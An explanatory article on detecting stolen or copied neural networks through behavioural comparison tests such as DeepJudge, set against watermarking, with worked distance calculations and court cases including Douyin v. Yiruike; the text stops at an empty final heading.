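# Detecting copied neural networks by comparing behaviour instead of embedding watermarks

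## How neural networks are copied and how owners try to prove it

A comparison test for neural networks is a way to judge whether someone made one trained network from another. The tester runs both networks on the same chosen inputs, measures how differently they respond, and treats an unusually small difference as evidence of copying. The owner's network is the reference model, and the suspected copy is the suspect model. A watermark, the older form of protection, is a secret signal the owner must put into the network beforehand. A comparison test doesn't require this step, so an owner can use it for a network that has been in service for years.

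Owners worry about copying because training a model costs far more than stealing one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Copy, Right?*, cite an estimate of $1.6 million for training BERT, a language model that is small by today's standards. Most research on stealing and detection, however, developed around image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into classes. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, gathered 97 papers on ways to steal a model's behaviour, 47 of which dealt with image classifiers.

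### A small image classifier

One of the networks that Chen and colleagues use sorts colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes, such as automobile, cat and horse. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000, and the network follows a standard design called ResNet-20. It has about 274,000 weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it classifies an image. The weights start at random values. During training, a program repeatedly feeds in labelled photographs, computes how wrong the network's answers are and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Chen and colleagues trained this network on 25,000 photographs, and it then correctly labelled 84.8% of the photographs in a separate set.

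The network's weights belong to neurons, which are arranged in layers. A photograph enters as 3,072 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel), and each layer uses the numbers it receives to compute new ones for the next layer. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that photograph. The last layer produces ten probabilities, one for each class, that add up to one. For a picture of a horse, it might give 0.90 to horse and 0.06 to deer, and split the remaining 0.04 among the other eight classes. The network labels the picture with the most probable class.

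Suppose someone alters the horse picture bit by bit until the network's score for deer overtakes its score for horse. When the two scores tie, the image lies on the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible images that separates one label's region from another's. Two networks can agree on most ordinary photographs and still have this surface in different places. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that decision boundaries are highly specific to a model, even among models trained on the same data.

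An adversarial example is an input with a small, calculated change, often too faint for a person to notice, that moves it across the network's decision boundary so that the network misclassifies it. The calculation usually uses the network's own weights, so the change is tailored to that network. An independent model, meaning one trained without any use of the reference model, will often still label the altered input correctly, while a copy tends to make the same mistake as the reference model. The difference is one of degree, because larger changes fool unrelated networks too.

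### Three ways to make a copy

In fine-tuning, the copier continues to train the reference model's weights on a small set of data for the same task. In the lightest version that Chen and colleagues consider, only the last layer changes. A heavier version adjusts every layer, and the heaviest resets the last layer to random values before retraining the whole network. The copier may do this to suit particular customers, or simply to stop the weights from matching the original exactly.

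Pruning removes the weights closest to zero, which usually contribute least. The copier deletes these (20% of all weights in Chen and colleagues' mild case, 60% in the severe one), then fine-tunes the rest to recover the lost accuracy. Engineers also prune networks for ordinary reasons, mainly to fit them onto phones and other small devices.

Fine-tuning and pruning both start from the weights, so the copier needs white-box access to the reference model, meaning the ability to read its weights and internal activity. Copiers can get this access in several ways. Some owners publish weights for academic use only, and anyone can then build a commercial product on them in breach of the terms. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) points out that an insider can sell the file, or malware can fetch it from the owner's machine. Other companies send the whole model to their customers. Sun, Liu and colleagues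 (2023), in *Deep Intellectual Property Protection*, put the share of model providers who guard their models with licences or encryption at around 60%, and they think a determined attacker can get past those measures too.

Model extraction requires much less access. The copier has only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and receive answers, as with any paid online service. To extract the CIFAR-10 classifier, the copier collects images, sends them to the service, records the ten probabilities returned for each, and trains a new network to give the same answers. The probabilities carry information about where the old network's decision boundary lies, but no weights are copied.

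The images need not come from the owner's data. Chen and colleagues try three other sources. One method starts with 1,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs and generates more by altering them in calculated ways. Another uses CIFAR-100, a related collection with different classes. The third builds its queries from random noise, so it needs no photographs, but it requires a huge number of queries. Oliynyk and colleagues identify other factors that make copying easier or harder, such as whether the service returns full probabilities or only a label, whether the copier knows the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), and whether a pretrained network can serve as a starting point.

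They also distinguish two measures of the copier's success. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the new network labels correctly. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same label as the original, right or wrong. The difference matters for detecting copies because two good classifiers will agree on easy pictures even if neither was copied from the other, whereas shared mistakes are harder to explain by skill alone.

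Extraction is nearly as old as the market for prediction services. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) described working attacks on BigML and Amazon, and found confidence scores especially useful to the attacker. Attackers who received only labels could still retrain a substitute, though less effectively. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, attribute the weakness to the interface itself, since a service has to answer queries to be worth paying for, and an attacker can use each round of answers to choose better queries for the next.

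The technique overlaps with distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" network on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Developers routinely do this with their own models, but makers of language models now openly dispute its use on competitors' models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar allegation against Moonshot in September 2026, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses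 of American models' output in training Chinese ones. Anthropic's figures count traffic and do not by themselves show how much of it shaped any particular rival model. Determining that would require examining the model.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

Like the copier's access to the reference model, the owner's access to the suspect model can be white-box or black-box. With white-box access, the owner can read the suspect's weights and record its neurons' activations. With black-box access, the owner can only submit inputs and see the output probabilities, or perhaps just the labels. The copier's method does not determine which kind of access the owner gets. For example, a thief who took the full weights may well put the copy behind a paid service, which gives the owner only black-box access.

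The first neural-network watermarks needed white-box access, because they were strings of bits stored in the weights. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues believed their 2017 paper, *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, was the first attempt of this kind. Their method picks one layer and averages its filters, the small grids of weights that slide across the image. The average is a list of numbers, *w*, that stays the same if a copier shuffles the filters, which would otherwise be an easy way to scramble the message. The owner holds a secret table with one row of numbers for each bit. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each entry of *w* by the matching entry in that bit's row and adds up the products. If the total is zero or more, the bit is 1, and if it is negative, the bit is 0.

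Writing the string takes a change to training. Instead of minimising the ordinary error alone, the training program minimises

E(w) = E₀(w) + λEᵣ(w)

where E₀ is the error on the original task, Eᵣ is a penalty that grows as the secret table reads out the wrong bits, and λ sets the weight of that penalty (0.01 in their experiments). This works because a large network has many different settings of its weights that do the job about equally well, and the penalty steers training towards one that also carries the message. Chen and colleagues wrote a 128-bit signature into their CIFAR-10 classifier in this way, as a yardstick for their own method.

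The other kind of watermark lies in the network's behaviour. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, adapted it from backdooring, an attack that trains a hidden fault into a model. The owner chooses a set of trigger inputs, assigns them secret, deliberately wrong labels, and trains the network to give those labels. In an example built by Chen and colleagues, 500 photographs of automobiles carry an apple logo in the bottom right corner and the label "cat". The trained network should classify ordinary cars as cars and apple-marked cars as cats. The owner can check a suspect model with only black-box access, by sending it marked cars and counting how many it labels "cat". In Adi and colleagues' scheme, the owner also locks the triggers in a cryptographic commitment, which hides them from everyone else and prevents the owner from changing them later.

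Both kinds of watermarking are invasive, since the owner must alter the network's training or train a finished network further. A non-invasive method requires no change to the reference model or its training. Cao and colleagues argue that invasiveness is a particular problem for older networks that an owner cannot easily retrain. They add that watermarking reduces accuracy, although Uchida and colleagues and Adi and colleagues report no noticeable loss from their own schemes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks have an advantage because they can encode the owner's identity, which similarity between two models does not reveal.

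Cao and colleagues' IPGuard was an early non-invasive alternative. It relies on a fingerprint, a distinguishing behaviour or property that a trained model already has. In IPGuard, the fingerprint is how the model labels points close to its decision boundary. The owner finds a set of such points, records the reference model's labels for them, and later sends the same points to the suspect model. If most of the labels match, the suspect is probably a copy. The points have to be near the boundary because any competent classifier would label distant points the same way, but they can't be right on it because the slightest fine-tuning would flip their labels. Cao and colleagues treat a match as grounds for gathering other evidence and perhaps going to court, not as proof.

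### DeepJudge

Jialuo Chen, Jingyi Wang and seven co-authors posted the DeepJudge framework in December 2021 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2022. It takes the reference model, the suspect model and some of the owner's data, from which it selects seeds, by default ordinary examples that the reference model classifies with high confidence. With black-box access to the suspect, it generates adversarial examples from the seeds. White-box access also lets it generate inputs that drive individual neurons to extreme activations. It then runs both models on these test inputs and computes up to six distances, each measuring one kind of difference in their behaviour. Two of the distances need only the suspect's outputs, and the other four need its internal activations. The tester sets a threshold for each distance using control models, which are networks known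 to be independent of the reference model. DeepJudge classifies the suspect as a copy if more than half of the available distances are at or below their thresholds. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *DeepJudge*, later demonstrated a public version of the tool at ICSE, a software-engineering conference.

The design is based on the argument that the more faithfully a thief reproduces the reference model, the more the copy will behave like it, so better copies should be easier to detect. This is persuasive if the thief wants a replica, but weaker if the thief only wants a network that performs the same task, since a classifier can be accurate even if its decision boundary differs from the original's.

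A few months earlier, *ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had proposed detecting reused models by testing and comparing them. Chen and colleagues distinguish testing from fingerprinting, which aims for uniqueness by finding a single trait that sets the model apart from all others. Testing aims for completeness, so it measures as many aspects of the model as possible, including ones it shares with other networks. They favour testing because a copier can disturb any one trait, by accident or on purpose, more easily than several at different depths of the network. They would still include a good fingerprint as one more black-box measurement. Sun and colleagues' survey does not make this distinction and classes methods with several measurements as fingerprinting, along with those that use one.

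## What counts as a copy of a neural network

Whether a network is a copy depends on how it was made, but DeepJudge measures how it behaves. Two networks with separate origins can behave alike, and a copier can change a network until it behaves quite differently from the original. To judge how well a comparison test works, researchers therefore need a rule for what counts as a copy that doesn't depend on the test.

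Chen and colleagues treat any network made from the reference model as involving "a certain level of copying", and exempt only networks trained independently. In their experiments, the copies are fine-tuned, pruned and extracted versions of the reference model. The non-copies have the same architecture but start from new random weights. Some are trained on the same half of the data as the reference model, and others on the remaining half.

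This rule is easy to apply in a laboratory, where the researchers made every network. In practice, Chen and colleagues admit, it can be hard to judge what degree of similarity amounts to "real copying". One of DeepJudge's distances is the gap between the two networks' accuracy on adversarial examples built against the reference model. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, they found that this gap averages 0.00 when the copier retrains only the last layer, 0.19 after fine-tuning of every layer, 0.32 after heavy pruning, 0.72 for one type of extracted copy and about 0.92 for independent models. Distances also tend to grow as the copier fine-tunes on more data or prunes more weights. Because these values have no natural cutoff for real copying, someone has to choose one, and Chen and colleagues leave their decision rule adjustable for that reason.

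### Hard cases

Suppose an employee takes the owner's training photographs and uses them to train a network of the same design from a new random start. The new network does the same job about as well as the reference model, but it is independent under the rule of descent because neither its weights nor its training labels came from that model. Sharing training data also made almost no difference to the distance above, which averaged 0.92 for networks trained on the reference model's photographs and 0.93 for those trained on the other half of the collection. The owner may have a good complaint about the photographs, but a test for copied models should not flag this network.

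An extracted network, by contrast, counts as a copy because it learned from the reference model's answers, even though it may never have seen the owner's photographs. One of the extraction methods Chen and colleagues used produced CIFAR-10 networks with an accuracy of only 40%, less than half the original's, and DeepJudge classified them as non-copies. Chen and colleagues respond that these should not count as successful extractions. That makes sense if the aim is to protect the owner's business, since few customers would pay for such a poor classifier. But it defines a copy by how much of the original's value the copier obtained, rather than by descent from the original.

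Extraction can also produce a near-duplicate of a network whose file the copier never accessed. Chen and colleagues mention an attack that uses queries to recover the weights to floating-point precision. In an intermediate case, a developer might label a million photographs by hand and have the reference model label another thousand. The resulting network is partly copied under the rule of descent, but the rule sets no threshold for how much copying matters.

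In transfer learning, a developer takes a network trained for one task and retrains it for another, keeping early layers that detect simple features useful for many kinds of picture. Chen and colleagues replaced the last layer of their CIFAR-10 classifier and retrained the network to sort photographs of house numbers into five classes. The new network doesn't compete with the original, but it is still derived from it. DeepJudge's two black-box distances can't compare the two networks, because one gives ten probabilities and the other gives five. All four white-box distances identified the new network as a copy.

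The hardest case for a comparison test is two networks with a common ancestor. For example, two companies might separately fine-tune a university's published image classifier to read X-rays. If one accused the other of copying, the accusation would be false, because neither used the other's network. Yet both networks may have inherited much of their behaviour from the university's model. Chen and colleagues trained all their independent models from random weights, so their experiments do not show how different two networks fine-tuned from the same model would be. A fair test would need to include such networks among the control models used to set its thresholds.

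### DeepTaster and stolen data

Some researchers count a network as stolen if it was trained on stolen data. Park, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *DEEPTASTER*, set out to detect such networks even if the thief chose a different architecture. They take several networks trained on the owner's data and calculate the small changes that turn ordinary images into adversarial examples for each network. They use a Fourier transform to convert each change into a pattern of spatial frequencies, then train a detector to recognise the patterns typical of those networks. If the detector recognises more than half of a suspect's patterns, they classify the suspect as stolen.

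Park and colleagues compared their method with DeepJudge, using a larger CIFAR-10 classifier, a ResNet-18, as the reference model. They count every suspect in the table below as stolen, but under Chen and colleagues' rule, only the suspects that started from the reference model's weights are copies.

| How the suspect was made | Started from the reference model's weights? | Share DeepJudge classified as copies |
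|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | Yes | 100% |
| Fine-tuned on some of the original training data | Yes | 100% |
| Pruned, then fine-tuned | Yes | 100% |
| Retrained on CIFAR-10 plus five new classes | Yes | 100% |
| Transferred to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits | Yes | 0% |
| New network trained on part of CIFAR-10 | No | 10% |
| New network trained on CIFAR-10 plus five new classes | No | 40% |
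| Network trained on MNIST first, then on CIFAR-10 | No | 0% |

The low scores in the last three rows reflect a disagreement about what counts as a copy. A new network trained on part of CIFAR-10 is almost exactly what Chen and colleagues use as an independent model. By their standard, DeepJudge correctly cleared 90% of these networks and wrongly flagged the other 10%. The 40% in the next row is worse by that standard because every detection there is a false alarm, but Park and colleagues count the same detections as successes.

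DeepJudge failed on the transfer to MNIST. The thief built the suspect from the stolen network, so it is a copy under both definitions, but DeepJudge detected it 0% of the time. DeepJudge needed at least three of its four white-box distances to fall below their thresholds, and on average two did. The other two were more than twice their thresholds. Looser thresholds would not have solved the problem, because on both of those distances an unrelated network trained on a different photograph collection, Tiny-ImageNet, was closer to the reference model than the suspect was.

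This result conflicts with Chen and colleagues' test on house numbers, where all four distances gave the right answer. The two teams used different networks and different new tasks. Park and colleagues also froze the lowest 30% of the layers during retraining and used a high learning rate on the rest. The layer they measured may also matter. Chen and colleagues recommend shallow layers for two of the distances, but frozen layers should respond to an image almost exactly as they did before retraining, so the large distances Park and colleagues report suggest that they measured deeper in the network.

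The comparison is also limited because Park and colleagues used only DeepJudge's white-box distances, so their results don't show how its black-box tests would have done. They also chose the thresholds after seeing the test results, and acknowledge that such thresholds may be unachievable in practice. Choosing them this way gives DeepJudge an advantage, but only under Park and colleagues' definition of theft. On two of the four distances, the thresholds were so loose that new networks trained on CIFAR-10 fell below them on average. Chen and colleagues' procedure would have prevented this, because it uses such networks to set the thresholds.

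Thresholds on those two distances strict enough to exclude new networks trained on part of the same data would also have excluded the pruned copies, which were farther from the reference model. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, pruned copies were always much closer than new networks. Park and colleagues' pruning was unusually destructive, leaving one network with an accuracy of 21%, and the two teams may also have computed the distances differently. Park and colleagues' table is therefore reasonable evidence that transfer learning can defeat DeepJudge, but weak evidence about its general accuracy.

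DeepTaster's tests show that it can recognise networks trained on CIFAR-10, but not whether the dataset was stolen, because all the non-infringing networks in the tests were trained on other datasets. CIFAR-10 is public, and a network trained on a lawful download should produce much the same patterns as one trained on a stolen copy. The detector also has to be trained on the suspect network's architecture in advance. It caught none of the CIFAR-10 networks built on two architectures that were missing from its training.

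A court can rule on the misuse of data without deciding whether anyone copied a model. *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from the Beijing Communist Party committee's office for law-based governance, describes a case in which one company collected 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech recordings and another offered 200 of those hours for download on its own website. The Beijing Internet Court found too little originality in the selection and arrangement for copyright, and rejected a trade-secret claim because the first company had already published those 200 hours. It still awarded 100,000 yuan plus 2,300 yuan in costs for unfair competition, partly because of how the second company had treated the open-source licence. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment.

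### Douyin v. Yiruike

The same casebook describes China's first final judgment protecting the structure and parameters (chiefly the weights) of an AI model. On 15 June 2020 Douyin, which runs the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, launched an effect that redraws a user's face as a manga character in real time. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), Douyin trained the model on characters hand-drawn by artists, paired with data from real people, and repeatedly adjusted the model's architecture and parameters. On 4 August Yiruike Information Technology added a similar "girl manga" effect to its app, B612. Douyin sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition and asked for more than 5 million yuan.

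The trial took place in Beijing's Chaoyang District People's Court. Technical experts compared the drawings and found the same overall style, similar facial details and similar flaws. Shared flaws suggest copying for the same reason that shared mistakes do in a comparison test. The experts also compared the models themselves and found them nearly identical in structure, convolutional-layer data, resolution and activation functions (the non-linear functions that neurons apply to their sums). This was white-box evidence, but the comparison was more like checking two manuscripts against each other than running DeepJudge.

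Yiruike said that it had commissioned another company to develop its effect independently. The court said Yiruike had to support this claim with evidence, but according to the Beijing casebook, Yiruike never produced valid evidence of the development process, the training data or the tuning. On appeal, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court also noted that Yiruike had submitted no evidence of substantial differences between the models.

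The appeal court did not decide the case on the missing evidence alone. According to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), it considered whether Yiruike was likely to have had access to Douyin's work, how closely the models matched, and whether there was evidence of independent development. Together, these factors made it "highly probable" that Yiruike had directly used Douyin's structure and parameters. Without evidence to the contrary, Yiruike had to bear the consequences. An independent developer with good records could have answered the same accusation, even if its model closely resembled Douyin's.

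The trial court awarded Douyin 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, and rejected its other claims. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment on 31 March 2025. It relied on Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause that requires businesses to act in good faith and respect business ethics. Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained users and income from it, which gave it a competitive interest that the law protects. Yiruike had avoided the time and expense of preparing data and training a model, then competed for the same users with a close substitute.

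Copyright was a poorer fit. 吴 and 郑 (2026), in *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护*, an analysis from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explain that copyright protects the way code or data is expressed, but not the underlying algorithm or the content of the data. Much of the value of Douyin's model lay in numbers that a training program had calculated, and it is hard to find an author's expression in those. The unfair-competition claim avoided this problem because it depended on Douyin's investment and Yiruike's conduct. However, it gave Douyin narrower protection than ownership of the weights would have. The same reasoning would be harder to apply to a researcher who copied the model and never competed with Douyin.

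The Supreme People's Court included the case in a list of typical unfair-competition cases on 7 September 2025. China has no common-law system of binding precedent, but the court publishes these lists to encourage consistent decisions. Xu (2025), in *The Evolving China’s Judicial Practice in Anti-Unfair Competition*, written for a European Commission helpdesk, says the ruling established that model structures and parameters can be protected. The Beijing casebook, however, warns judges against stretching unfair-competition law too far. It says that "reasonable similarity" is lawful when it results from published research, legitimate technical improvement or substantial functional differences. Two companies that build on the same published research could need to rely on that rule.

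The OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case*, an April 2026 entry in the organisation's incident monitor, covers the Douyin case rather than a newer ruling. It describes a dispute in Beijing over a comic-style image effect, in which the court found unfair competition but no copyright infringement. China's top court has since issued its first general guidance on AI disputes. Its main concerns include deepfakes, misuse of personal information, algorithmic price discrimination and accidents involving autonomous vehicles, according to Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026).

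### Copyright, trade secrets and contracts in the US and EU

The main American and European statutes on copyright and trade secrets were not written for trained weights, so an owner has to rely on general rules. For copyright, the difficulty is human authorship. The US Copyright Office will not register work that a machine produces automatically without creative input from a human author, according to its 2023 guidance on AI-generated material, as summarised in Zhong Lun (2025), a survey by a Chinese law firm. That guidance concerns works such as pictures and text, but it suggests an objection to copyright in weights, since a training program sets them automatically.

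Human choices about the data, the architecture and the aim of the training may not be enough to bring a network's weights under copyright. US copyright law excludes systems and methods of operation, however original, and the EU's Software Directive protects the expression of a program but not the ideas behind it. The code that trains or runs a network is easier to protect under these rules than the weights are. Even if weights did qualify, copyright would be hard to apply to an extracted model, because the copier normally reproduces the network's behaviour without reproducing its numbers.

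Trade-secret law suits unpublished weights better. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU Trade Secrets Directive, both from 2016, protect information that is secret, is valuable because it is secret, and has an owner who took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights on a company's guarded servers can meet these conditions without any proof of authorship, but they no longer qualify once the owner publishes them for anyone to download, even under a licence that forbids commercial use. 吴 and 郑 think trade secrets are becoming an important form of protection for AI companies in China too, and discuss a case in which a company obtained protection for a recommendation algorithm that used existing models. They caution that AI systems combine many elements and are opaque, which makes it difficult to say exactly what the secret is.

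American and European law both allow independent discovery and leave room for reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by examining it. An insider who takes a file of weights has no such excuse. A customer who extracts a model by sending queries to a paid service has a better argument, having only studied answers that the owner agreed to sell. The owner can respond that the customer broke the terms of service or used fraudulent accounts. A comparison test might show that the new network learned from the old one, but not whether the customer obtained the answers lawfully.

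In extraction cases, the owner's claim can depend largely on the contract. Zhong Lun notes that OpenAI's user agreement transfers the rights in a model's output to the user. Under terms like these, an owner would struggle to claim copyright in the answers a rival used for training, and would instead need a clause that forbids such use. A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. If a customer collects the answers and passes them to another company, the owner may have a claim against the customer but no contract with the company that trained the rival model. To bring that claim, the owner would need account records linking the queries to the customer.

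## How the distance between two networks is measured

Whichever legal claim an owner brings, a comparison test provides evidence in the form of numbers that measure how differently two networks behave. DeepJudge's two black-box distances are the robustness distance (RobD) and the Jensen-Shannon distance (JSD). Its four white-box distances are the neuron output distance (NOD), neuron activation distance (NAD), layer output distance (LOD) and layer activation distance (LAD). In the formulas below, n is the number of test inputs, and a distance of zero means the measurement found no difference.

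### Distances between outputs

For RobD, each adversarial example built against the reference model keeps the true label of the photograph it came from, so an altered picture of a cat still counts as a cat. RobD is the gap in accuracy on these inputs:

RobD = |accuracy of suspect model − accuracy of reference model|

JSD compares the models' full lists of probabilities. For one input, let p be the reference model's list, q the suspect's list, and m the average of the two, class by class. A standard measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, K, gives the gap between a list and that average:

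K(p, m) = p₁ ln(p₁/m₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/m₂) + …

JSD = average over all inputs of ½ [K(p, m) + K(q, m)]

With natural logarithms, JSD ranges from 0 for identical lists to about 0.69 for lists that put all their probability on different classes. Statisticians often use "distance" only for the square root of this quantity, but Chen and colleagues define JSD without the root. They consider it especially useful against model extraction, because an extracted copy learned from the probabilities that JSD compares.

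An invented example shows how the two distances behave. Three networks classify pictures as cat, dog or horse. The table gives each network's probabilities in that order, followed by the resulting label. The four inputs are adversarial examples that fool the reference model.

| Input | True label | Reference model | Near copy | Independent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 (dog) | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 (dog) | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 (cat) |
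| 2 | dog | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 (horse) | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 (horse) | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 (dog) |
| 3 | horse | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 (cat) | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 (cat) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 (horse) |
| 4 | cat | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 (dog) | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 (cat) | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 (horse) |

The reference model labels none of the four correctly, so its accuracy is 0. The near copy gets only input 4 right, so its accuracy and RobD are both 0.25. The independent model gets the first three right, so its RobD is 0.75.

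The near copy's JSD is calculated for each input and then averaged. For input 1, the average of the two models' lists is 0.25, 0.65, 0.1. K for the reference model is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.65) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1), or −0.045 + 0.052 + 0 = 0.007. K for the near copy is also 0.007, so half the sum of the two K values is 0.007. Inputs 2 and 3 have the same numbers in a different order, so they also give 0.007. Input 4, where the copy recovers the right label, gives 0.054. The average over the four inputs is 0.02. For the independent model, the first three inputs give 0.223 each and the fourth gives 0.253, so its JSD is 0.23. Both distances are smaller for the near copy than for the independent model, as they should be.

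### RobD as the suspect's accuracy

The reference model is wrong on every input in this example, so RobD equals the suspect's accuracy. The same is true of any test that keeps only the adversarial examples that succeed against the reference model. RobD therefore measures whether attacks built for one network also fool another, a property called transfer, but not whether the two networks make the same mistake. On input 4, the reference model predicts dog and the independent model predicts horse, yet this error lowers the independent model's RobD as much as a shared error would.

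Another suspect might be wrong on all four inputs but never give the same wrong answer as the reference model. On each input, it assigns a probability of 0.2 to the true class, 0.1 to the reference model's answer and 0.7 to the remaining class. Its RobD is 0, the same as an exact duplicate's, although it disagrees with the reference model on every label. Its JSD is 0.25, higher than the independent model's. Computing both metrics therefore helps avoid mistaking such a network for a copy.

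Unrelated networks share some weaknesses. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) found that the decision boundaries of different models lie close together, and that a significant fraction of the changes that fool one model also fool another. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the average RobD of about 0.92 for independent models means that they labelled at least 92% of the altered photographs correctly. When the researchers tripled the size of the permitted change, the average fell to about 0.57. A RobD value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack settings.

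Since RobD can be read as accuracy, a bad classifier gets a low RobD whether or not it was copied. The extracted CIFAR-10 networks with only 40% accuracy had an average RobD of 0.50, far below the threshold, and DeepJudge cleared them only because their JSD was slightly too high. These networks did learn from the reference model, but any network that mislabels most ordinary photographs will probably mislabel most altered ones too. Chen and colleagues' independent models were all about as accurate as the reference model, so their experiments did not test how often a poor but independent network would fall below the RobD threshold. Recording each suspect's accuracy on the unaltered photographs as well would help separate copying from poor accuracy.

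A more direct approach is to look for shared mistakes. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a deliberately simple baseline that does this without adversarial examples. The owner sends the suspect an unaltered photograph that the reference model mislabels. If the suspect gives the same wrong label, the baseline counts it as a copy. If the reference model calls a cat a dog, for example, a suspect that calls it a horse does not match. The owner can repeat the test with more photographs and take a majority vote. The baseline's name, the Anna Karenina Heuristic, comes from Tolstoy's line that every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

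### Distances inside the network

Suppose that a layer has two neurons. On one photograph their activations are 2.0 and 0.5 in the reference model, and 1.7 and 0.9 in the suspect model. NOD takes one neuron at a time and averages the size of the gap over all test inputs:

NOD = (1/n) Σ |a(x) − b(x)|

Here a(x) and b(x) are that neuron's activations in the two models on input x, and Σ sums over the inputs. With this one photograph, NOD is 0.3 for the first neuron and 0.4 for the second.

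LOD treats the activations of a whole layer as a single point in space and measures the straight-line distance between the two models' points:

LOD = (1/n) Σ √[(a₁(x) − b₁(x))² + (a₂(x) − b₂(x))² + …]

In the example, this is the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, or 0.5.

The other two distances ignore the size of the gap and consider only whether a neuron is active. The tester sets a cut-off level, and S equals 1 if the activation is above it and 0 if it is not:

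NAD = (1/n) Σ |S(a(x)) − S(b(x))|

NAD is the share of inputs on which a neuron is active in one model and inactive in the other. With a cut-off of 0.6, the first neuron is active in both models and has a NAD of 0. The second is active only in the suspect, so its NAD is 1. LAD is the average NAD of all the neurons in the layer, which is 0.5 in this case.

By these formulas, NAD and LAD cannot exceed 1, but Chen and colleagues report averages of about 11 and 5.4 for independent CIFAR-10 networks. Their printed values must be on another scale, possibly percentages. This doesn't affect their verdicts as long as the thresholds use the same scale, but other teams can't reliably compare their own results with the printed values until they know which scale was used.

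If the copier retrains only the last layer, all four white-box distances are exactly zero, since the layers they measure have not changed. When every layer was fine-tuned, NOD averaged 0.15 on CIFAR-10, compared with more than 3 for independent models. Chen and colleagues found that the distances based on activation status separated copies from independent models better than those based on the size of the output. A likely reason is that fine-tuning shifts many activations slightly without pushing them across the cut-off for counting a neuron as active.

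### Why internal distances need matching layers

All four formulas compare a neuron in one model with the neuron in the same position in the other. But in separately trained networks, a neuron's position has very little to do with what it responds to. The fifth neuron of a layer might respond to horizontal edges in one network and to patches of green in another. *Protecting Deep Learning Model Copyrights with Adversarial Example-Free Reuse Detection* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that this happens even when two networks have the same architecture, training data and settings, and differ only in their starting weights.

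A small NOD is strong evidence of shared weights because the arrangement of the neurons comes from the random initialization, and fine-tuning or pruning mostly preserves it. A large NOD is much weaker evidence of independence. A copier could shuffle the neurons in a layer and rearrange the next layer's weights to match. The network would give exactly the same outputs, but NOD would now compare neurons that have different functions. The tester would first have to work out which neurons correspond.

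An extracted copy starts from new random weights, so it doesn't inherit the original's arrangement. Chen and colleagues report only the two black-box distances for their extracted copies. If the copier also chose a different architecture, the two layers may have different numbers of neurons, which would make the subtraction impossible. In Luan and colleagues' tests, white-box DeepJudge could not handle distilled or extracted copies for this reason.

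To compare layers of different sizes, Luan and colleagues fit a linear map from the larger layer to the smaller one. They run both models on the same n photographs and record the activations in two tables, H₁ for the larger layer and H₂ for the smaller, with a row for each photograph and a column for each neuron. They then find the matrix W that brings H₁W as close as possible to H₂, which means predicting each neuron in the smaller layer from a weighted sum of those in the larger. The distance is the remaining difference between H₁W and H₂. They expect a copy's neurons to be easier to predict from the original's than an unrelated network's neurons would be.

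With white-box access, Luan and colleagues' method identified all 126 derived models in their collection and flagged none of the 60 independent ones they tested. The remaining difference for copies with another architecture or task was usually around 0.00001 or less, compared with 1 to 20 for independent models. Such a close fit may not be evidence of copying, because a linear map can usually reproduce any table of activations, related or not, if the larger layer has more neurons than there are photographs. Luan and colleagues used 1,000 photographs, and the second-last layer of ResNet-50, their largest network, has 2,048 neurons. The large differences they report for independent models count against this explanation, but the result would be more convincing with more photographs than neurons.

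### ModelDiff and changes of task

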